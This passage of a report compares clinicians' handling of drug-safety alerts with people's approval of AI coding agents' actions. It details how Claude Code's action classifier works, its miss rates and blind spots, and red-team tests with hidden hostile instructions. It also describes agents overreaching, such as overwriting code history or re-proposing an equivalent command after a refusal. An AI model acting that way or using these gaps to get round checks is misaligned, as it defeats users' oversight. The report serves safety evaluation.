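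A more recent trial suggests that at least some promises lead to action. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which recommended a drug when a primary care doctor opened the patient's chart. Doctors overrode 59.6 percent of the alerts, mostly with promises to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. Even when they accepted the suggested order, they often didn't sign it. Yet 49.9 percent of patients whose doctors saw the alert received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6 percent of those whose doctors didn't.

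So doctors often dismissed the alert and then followed its advice by placing an order in the usual way. Samal and colleagues didn't check whether each doctor kept their promise, so the doctors who promised to measure again may not be the ones who later changed the treatment. But a log that counted only orders placed through the alert would have missed much of the alert's effect.

### How a required reason becomes nominal

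Requiring doctors to give a reason for an override is meant to make them stop and think, and to tell colleagues why the order went ahead. It often does neither, because doctors must fill in the field to continue working and the software accepts any entry, whether or not it is true.

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres. The software required prescribers to type a reason for overriding a "critical" alert and sent the reason to the pharmacist who had to verify the order, but 53 percent of the reasons for critical alerts were blank. The researchers suspect that the software accepted a press of the space bar or enter key as an answer.

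Two pharmacists rated whether each reason would help a colleague decide if the order was safe. A useful reason had to show that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had acted to reduce the risk. Only 20 percent of overrides of critical alerts had one. Excluding blanks, the figure was 43 percent, so even prescribers who wrote something usually wrote too little to help. The software also asked for only one comment per ordering session and attached it to every alert in that session, so a sensible reason for one drug pair could also appear on the alert for a pair the prescriber had never considered.

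Replacing the text box with a menu gets rid of blank and nonsensical entries, but it also makes it easy to choose a reasonable-sounding reason without thinking. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama, nearly all of which doctors overrode. The most common reason (42.8 percent) was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although the alerts were for allergies, not interactions. Doctors told the researchers informally that they see so many false alerts that they often choose a meaningless reason, such as the default.

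Many of these overrides may still have been right. For 70 percent of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and for 52 percent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. A hospital that keeps giving someone the same drug has probably seen no serious reaction, though receiving a drug doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it. None of the nine most common reasons mentions earlier tolerance, so doctors may have had a good reason that wasn't on the menu. The stated reason, whether nominal or plausible, is therefore weak evidence of whether an override was right.

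#### Whether better menus help

The main finding of *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, by Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues, is that prescribers' override reasons were more appropriate with tailored menus. In a separate usability test, prescribers gave more clinically appropriate reasons when they could choose from a menu instead of typing, but three of them thought the new layout meant they couldn't override the alert at all.

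Doctors can give an appropriate reason for an override without it being true. "Will monitor as recommended" is an excellent reason for overriding a warfarin alert, and a menu that lists it first will collect many appropriate reasons. The Boston clinics had such a menu, and when researchers checked some of the promises to monitor against the records, they could confirm only about a third. A study would have to compare what doctors chose with what they then did, under both the old menu and the new one, to show that better wording leads to truer reasons.

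Hospitals could also make the promise easier to keep by using alerts that let the doctor take the promised step immediately, as Wright and colleagues recommend. If choosing "will monitor" ordered the test, the reason would be true at once. Another approach, which trials have tested, is to show doctors' reasons to their colleagues.

#### Short reasons can be good ones

A short reason can be useful. One comment in Samal and colleagues' trial was "angioedema to ACE!", which any clinician would understand to mean that the patient once had a dangerous swelling reaction to the kind of drug the alert recommended. Another was "On diltiazem for SVT instead", meaning that the patient was already taking a different drug for a heart-rhythm problem. One doctor typed only "x". The software accepted all three. A 20-character minimum would have rejected the "x", but also the angioedema comment, which was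 the most urgent of the three.

Some doctors gave vague but honest reasons because the alert appeared before they had seen the patient. They could hardly say more than "will discuss with patient". One complained in the text box, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

Doctors can accept an alert with as little thought as they override one. The alert in this trial came with the recommended drug order already ticked. Samal and colleagues examined eight orders that doctors had later cancelled as errors, and in four of them the patient had pointed out the mistake. One patient had noticed a drug on her list that she had never taken, and the doctor replied that ordering it might have been a misunderstanding. Four cases are few, but they show how a pre-ticked order can lead doctors to prescribe a drug unintentionally.

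### What an audit of agent approvals would record

Like the hospitals, companies that rely on people to approve an AI agent's actions face the question of whether the approvals on record reflect real decisions. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out, using a standard description of an AI agent that a bank or insurer could test. The description includes how much the agent does on its own.

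Under this proposal, a company can't describe its agent as supervised just because the software asks for approval. The log has to show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the company must class the agent as one that handles whole tasks by itself. This rule is sensible because it gives no credit for review in name only. Hsu and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers by planting harmless but incorrect actions, which the company would intercept before they run.

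The draft doesn't say how quick an approval must be to count as reflexive, or how many rejections are enough. Any threshold would be hard to defend, because few rejections may only mean that the agent is good, and a company that wants a better classification could tell its reviewers to wait ten seconds before clicking. Review time, edits and rejections can show that a review was nominal, for example if it was too quick for anyone to have read the request, but not that it was good.

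The clinical studies suggest several things to record besides those:

| What to record | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| The time from the request to the answer | Whether the user could have read it |
| Exactly what the screen showed, and the contents of any script the command would run | Whether the user had enough information to judge |
| Edits, comments and refusals | Whether the user changed anything |
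| What the agent did after a refusal | Whether the same action went ahead later in another form |
| Any rule that lets similar actions run without asking | How many actions one answer covered |
| Later outcomes, such as deleted data or a reversed change | Whether the action did damage |
| An expert's verdict, reached without knowing the outcome | Whether the approval was right given what the user could have known |

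The row on what follows a refusal comes from the Seoul emergency department, where doctors soon re-entered orders that the log had counted as withdrawn. Similarly, when a user refuses to let an agent run a command, the agent may propose another with the same effect. If the user approves the second command, the log shows one refusal and one approval, although the agent has done what the user refused to allow.

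Random sampling works less well for approvals of agent actions than for hospital overrides. When a fifth or more of overrides are wrong, a random sample of 300 contains many mistakes, but dangerous agent actions are much rarer. If the programmer in the example of 1,000 requests approved both dangerous ones, an auditor who examined 100 of the 970 approvals at random would have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one. Auditors would do better to concentrate on actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company, and to use planted errors to estimate how many dangers reviewers miss.

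No company appears to have published an audit of this kind. The vendors' figures on approvals are mostly counts of clicks, and Hsu and colleagues' draft describes what a company should measure but reports no measurements.

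## Experiments with planted errors: what reviewers of AI output catch

Researchers can calculate a detection rate from a planted-error test but not from an approval log, because in the test they know in advance which items are dangerous. The detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the number planted.

A reviewer who refuses everything catches every error, so a good test also counts how many harmless items the reviewer refuses. Ideally, errors would be as rare in the test as they are at work. But if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a participant would have to review about 1,000 requests for each planted error, so most researchers plant errors far more often. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so these tests may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work.

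### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous.

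Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
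| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both the classifier and the tester, 943 of the 1,053 (89.6 percent) would have been stopped, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed may have been harder for people too. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two confusing ones could also explain the shortfall.

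The comparison leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped. The testers also answered a stream of mostly routine requests, so their results can't show how well people would do if they saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful.

### Fewer catches in long sessions

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Habituation would produce such a decline, but the decline accounts for only about 4 percent of the misses. If testers had kept catching 17 percent throughout, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses.

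Even at the start of the session, Anthropic's testers caught less than the 20 percent that Turan's model assumes for a fully tired reviewer. A habit of approving requests formed during the session can't explain this, though some testers may have brought one from earlier work with coding agents.

The decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people instead of following the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. Suppose it always appeared after 40 minutes. A tester who read every request might have answered 20 by then, and one who clicked immediately might have answered 60. The group with 50 or more earlier requests would then consist mostly of people who had never been careful. To rule this out, the vendor would have had to swap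 in the dangerous command at a randomly assigned request number for each tester.

That group was also fairly small. If no other group did better than the early one's 17 percent, the overall rate of 13.6 percent means that at most about 28 percent of testers were in the group with the 5 percent rate.

### Why testers might approve a dangerous command

The testers were not working on their own code, and a command that wiped the test environment would have done them no harm, so skipping a request was not necessarily foolish. Programmers might read more carefully if a real database were at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, although these testers may have put that care into the coding.

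Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous, but doesn't report whether testers could explain what the commands would do.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the low human detection rate was among its best arguments for making the classifier the default. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for small design choices to reverse. But the choice of testers, commands and instructions could have changed the human figure a great deal, so that figure is weak evidence of how often programmers miss dangers in their own projects.

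### Experiments in which people refused more

People did much better in two other experiments on approving an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

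Thirty-four participants had to approve or block each action the assistant requested. They blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached, allowed 94.1 percent of the required ones, and took about 8 seconds per request. The requests described each action in plain language, including any cost or recipient. Some approvals of overreaching actions were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68 percent of the actions that overreached.

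Another 44 participants saw only 10 requests, because a model had already allowed 8 of the required actions. This raised the positive predictive value of a request, meaning the share of requests that should be refused, from 39 to 70 percent. If people adjust their attention to that share, this group should have blocked more, but it blocked 53.9 percent. Ten requests may be too few for people to notice that most of them deserve a refusal.

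Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the information shown in an approval request affects whether reviewers catch a problem. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

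Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests to approve an agent's action, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional request, with a short description of the action, approved 55 percent of the unsafe ones. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3 percent, and those who also saw the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, rearranged and with one sentence stating the combined effect. It approved 24.2 percent, although the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

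Lack of information therefore seems to explain many of the misses with conventional requests, but people still approved about a third of the unsafe requests even with every relevant fact on the screen. The log also slowed decisions, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the conventional request to 38.6 seconds, and participants who had it refused slightly more harmless requests.

These experiments and Anthropic's all asked people whether an agent could go ahead with an action, so their detection rates can be compared, with some caution:

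| Experiment | How common unsafe requests were | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action approved | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional request | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

Rarity may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a detection rate as low as 13.6 percent by itself, because people in the visual-search experiment still found 70 percent of the rare targets. Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do between requests, whereas participants in the other two experiments only judged requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, and recommend experiments that vary their frequency. Those experiments would have to keep the requests and the surrounding work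 the same.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

People can put effort into checking an agent's work and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent).

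One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
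|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Investigated a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Most failures came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise it. An audit that recorded only whether reviewers ran extra checks would have given nearly all of them credit.

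The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill seemed to help, since the six beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but both groups were small. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

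After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They recognised the defects more often, though they didn't check more often. Practice may have contributed, but one participant said that failing a task they had thought was fine suggested there might be traps. Few programmers learn so quickly what they have missed, so the 28 percent figure is probably closer to ordinary work.

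The extra care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence that a single success can restore a reviewer's trust.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar overconfidence among people checking a web-browsing agent. In their first study, the agent made the errors itself. Twelve employees of a large technology company asked it, among other things, how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

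The researchers later gave another small group a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error.

Most of these experiments don't show whether people would have avoided the same mistakes by doing the task themselves. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes that comparison for web pages designed to manipulate visitors. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent, without knowing what the study was about. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

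### Doctors given wrong drafts and wrong advice

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on AI-drafted replies much like the one that approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 simulated patient messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or omissions that could harm a patient.

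According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and three quarters considered the drafts safe. If 13 to 15 is the range across the four errors, 25 to 35 percent of the doctors caught each one. They sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, which is 7 to 9 doctors per error. So at least four doctors per error must have edited the draft and left the mistake in it. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would count those replies as checked.

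A doctor checking a draft has to find a wrong sentence or notice a missing one, and then write the correction, which is harder than refusing a command. The doctors still had a higher detection rate than Anthropic's testers. But they were working in their own field, and more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, so their higher rate isn't evidence that drafts are easier to check than commands.

Wrong advice can also lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those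 doctors named the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of their cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other doctors.

The average understates the effect of the bad advice, because half of the first group's cases had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the first group was right in only about 62 percent of the cases with bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

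This is not a detection rate, because some doctors may have reached the right diagnosis without looking at the bad advice, and others may have doubted the advice but had no better idea. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, make a related objection to experiments that score only whether a clinician follows an AI recommendation. In a real clinic, even a wrong suggestion might lead a doctor to order a test that reveals the true problem. Written cases leave out these chances to recover, as well as the interruptions that make errors more likely.

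A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, shows how much wrong advice can sway even specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating they believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions improving accuracy, but it is hard to see why radiologists would do so badly with wrong suggestions unless they were deferring to them.

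### Doctors handling simulated drug alerts

Researchers used a similar method on drug alerts long before AI agents existed. For *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts* (2010), van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues asked 18 junior doctors at a Rotterdam hospital to enter orders for six invented patients. The doctors thought they were testing how easy the software was to use. They worked under time pressure in a noisy room with pagers going off. The researchers designed the orders to trigger 13 alerts, of which seven should have been overridden and six should have led the doctor to change the order.

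In the fuller account in van der Sijs's thesis, the doctors handled 63 of 211 alerts wrongly (30 percent). They took the wrong action in 51 cases and gave a wrong reason in 34, sometimes for the right action. The thesis's results table shows that they acted correctly on about 89 percent of the alerts they should have overridden but only 60 percent of those that called for a changed order. Park and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the Seoul emergency department.

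The researchers classed only 8 of the 63 mistakes as errors made without conscious thought. Three of those involved an alert that replaced another in the same window, where a doctor could assume that the first click hadn't worked. In 40 cases, the doctor applied a rule that was wrong or didn't fit the patient. Some doctors promised to monitor kidney function when the danger was low blood pressure, a mistake that a menu entry such as "will monitor" would hide.

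Five of the 18 doctors made remarks that suggested alert fatigue, and one said, "you simply skip them". But several trusted an alert too much. It gave a maximum dose of valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, that was too high for this patient's nerve pain, and five doctors followed it. Three of them said they would check the dose later.

The 60 percent can't be compared with the detection rates for AI output, because each alert told the doctor where to look. Even with that help, results depended heavily on the drug. All 18 doctors avoided a thousandfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, and 15 entered the correct dose before any alert could appear. But 15 mishandled a warning about starting captopril, a blood-pressure drug, in a patient already taking a diuretic. The two drugs are a standard combination, and doctors can usually override that warning safely, but this patient was a rare exception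 who needed a lower starting dose.

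## Trials of redesigned alerts and approval systems

Hospitals have responded to overrides by showing fewer alerts, making them harder to dismiss, or sending them to pharmacists. A redesign can reduce interruptions without changing prescriptions, and changed prescriptions don't always make patients safer. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of alert designs and found that few reported both how often prescribers followed the advice and what happened to patients.

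### Sorting alerts by severity

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One centre tiered its alerts by severity and blocked any order that triggered the most severe kind, which is called a "hard stop". The other didn't vary its alerts by severity. Over a year, clinicians complied with 29 percent of about 32,000 alerts at the tiered centre and 10 percent of about 39,000 at the other.

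For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100 percent at the tiered centre, where a hard stop left clinicians no choice, and 34 percent at the other, where clinicians could override the warnings and did so about two times in three. The 100 percent rate is therefore not evidence that clinicians paid attention to the alerts. Moderately severe alerts are a fairer test of tiering because clinicians at both centres could override them. Compliance with those was again 29 percent at the tiered centre and 10 percent at the other.

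Tiering may therefore have changed prescribing, but the centres also had different staff and patients, and nobody assigned the designs at random. Hussain and colleagues found no clear advantage for tiered alerts across the studies they reviewed. Paterno and colleagues worked from alert logs, which don't show whether patients were harmed less.

A hospital can also switch off its less serious alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after an urban medical centre did this. The share of drug orders that triggered at least one alert of any kind fell from 25.6 to 16 percent, and about 22,600 fewer orders were interrupted.

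The change greatly reduced interruptions, but it may also have prevented some useful changes to orders. Clinicians had previously accepted 5.3 percent of alerts. If they would have accepted the discarded alerts at the same rate, the centre lost roughly 1,200 changes to orders in five months. Some of those changes would have been unnecessary, and clinicians probably accepted the milder alerts less often than the rest, so the true loss could be much smaller.

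Showing milder alerts without interrupting the doctor is a compromise, but it makes them easier to miss. In one simulation, prescribers made errors 3.6 times as often with alerts that didn't interrupt them as with alerts they had to answer, although both kinds were better than no alert.

### Making alerts harder to dismiss

Two randomised trials at University of Pennsylvania hospitals tested tougher alerts for patients on warfarin. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied warfarin prescribed with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. According to the trial's registry entry on Veeva, the new alert required prescribers to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it. The comparison group got a commercial alert that didn't require a response. The new alert changed prescribing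 little, which is unsurprising because clinicians elsewhere often entered blanks or nonsense in such fields.

The other trial tested a much stricter alert for prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Boston doctors could override their alert for this combination by picking a reason from a list. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, call the stricter alert a nearly hard stop. Clinicians saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, and the software blocked the order. They could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy, or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did only seven times.

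The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to either this alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57.2 percent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 times the alert would have appeared in the other group.

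The true difference may be smaller, because a pharmacist could easily take more than 10 minutes to phone, and a clinician who cancelled the order after the call would still count as having ignored the risk. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the trial contains fewer than 194 independent decisions. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, perhaps because clinicians learned that a phone call would get the order through, but the groups still differed at the end.

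The hospitals' research ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because treatment had gone wrong for four patients in the alert group:

- One received the antibiotic three days late.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection.
- Two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

That is 1 in 13 of the patients whose orders triggered the alert. Strom and Schinnar found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine also reports that none of the four was harmed. But nobody compared bleeding in the two groups, so we don't know whether the alert prevented more harm than it risked. Before the trial, the same board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group.

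Claude Code has hard stops too. In auto mode, Anthropic designed the action classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Needlessly blocking an agent's action usually does less harm than needlessly blocking a patient's medication. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a wrong block typically means one more attempt. The agent could also look for another way to do the same damage, but Anthropic instructs it not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

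### Sending the warning to a colleague

Hussain and colleagues found only one kind of redesign that appeared to make prescribers follow more advice. It sent the warning to a pharmacist, who could then contact the prescriber.

Researchers measure acceptance of alerts in two ways. Some count only clicks inside the alert, while others also search the patient's record for a later change. In three studies that used both methods, including later changes raised the measured acceptance from 26 to 41 percent, from 40 to 66 percent, and from 18 to 47 percent. To compare designs, Hussain and colleagues therefore used only the 22 studies that had searched the record, although some of the changes counted might have happened without any alert.

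Prescribers accepted 38.7 percent of advice in pop-ups and 61.6 percent of advice delivered in other ways. Only seven studies tested an alternative to pop-ups, and four of those sent the warnings to pharmacists. These four covered areas such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where prescribers may accept advice more readily no matter who gives it.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists are more polite than pop-ups, know more about drugs and discard irrelevant warnings. Discarding irrelevant warnings alone could produce most of the improvement. In the earlier example of 1,000 drug orders, the software issues 108 alerts, 9 of them correct. Suppose a pharmacist reads all 108 and phones the prescriber about 10, including 8 of the 9 real problems. If the prescriber changes those 8 orders and rejects the advice about the other 2, acceptance is 80 percent.

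That is close to the 79.2 percent in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, where pharmacists also contacted prescribers about only a small share of the cases they reviewed. The prescriber in the example gets 10 interruptions instead of 108, but the pharmacist still has to read every alert. The acceptance rate doesn't count the ninth real problem, which never reaches the prescriber.

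Another option is to let the prescriber decide when to involve a pharmacist. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes an 18-month randomised trial in which some alerts about blood thinners include a button for requesting a pharmacist's review of the prescription. A similar button could let a programmer ask a colleague about a command they don't understand. Claude Code's standard approval request doesn't have one.

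Prescribers might also give better reasons for an override if they know a colleague will read them, but at the Veterans Affairs hospitals more than half of the reasons for critical alerts were blank even though they went to a pharmacist. The Philadelphia clinicians usually had to speak to a pharmacist, and far fewer of them went ahead with the order. They may have been deterred by having to justify it to a person or by the effort of making a call. A software company could show a programmer's reason for approving a risky command to the rest of the team, though the effort of giving a reason might alone account for any drop in approvals.

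### From asking about everything to an action classifier

Claude Code's auto mode resembles tiering in that most actions run without interrupting anyone. Anthropic described how it worked in March 2026, when the company introduced it. An action goes through up to three checks:

1. **Allowed categories.** Actions that only read or search files run immediately, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
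2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without further review, since the user can inspect the changes later with version control, software that records each saved version of the code.
3. **The action classifier.** Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to a language model that allows or blocks it.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without explanation and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second runs only if the filter flags an action, and in it the model reasons step by step and makes a final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower and more expensive reasoning is seldom necessary.

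The classifier has to judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents, which a person may not see when approving `python3 setup.py`. If a user asks "can we fix this?", the classifier should treat that as a question, not as permission to make the change.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from using its explanations to get an action approved, and makes it harder for hostile text on a web page to influence the decision. Human reviewers don't usually have this protection, because the approval request includes a short description of the command's purpose. But the classifier is missing some useful facts. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for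 example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

#### How often it was wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
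| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut the classifier's needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. But it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had correctly flagged, which raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

The 17 percent miss rate is about 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and if those are harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

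In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The user knows whether they meant that, so they could supply information the classifier lacks, but only if the software prompts them for it.

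Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict the user's answer instead. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in imagined situations, then built a model to predict each person's decisions. The model was right 85.1 percent of the time overall and 94.4 percent of the time on its high-confidence predictions. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was only 66.9 percent.

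Predicting a user's decision is useful only if that decision would be a good one. The participants often allowed too much or too little, and perfect predictions would repeat those mistakes. A model trained on programmers who approve 97 percent of requests would learn mainly to approve.

#### Later tests

In August, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. These attacks were malicious, so the 7 percent doesn't replace the 17 percent for an agent that overreached while trying to help.

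In another test, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to hide hostile instructions in material that agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent, and the test provides limited evidence about the classifier.

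The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, a fall of about 70 percent. The results are a poor guide to how the two products compare now, because Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

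Figures from customers are harder to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. If the classifier blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session of 25 harmless actions has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one block.

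### The price of fewer interruptions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March error rates, the classifier would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous. If the agent instead asked for approval of every action, one request in 1,000 would be for a dangerous action. With the classifier, the other 2 dangerous actions would run without anyone having a chance to refuse them.

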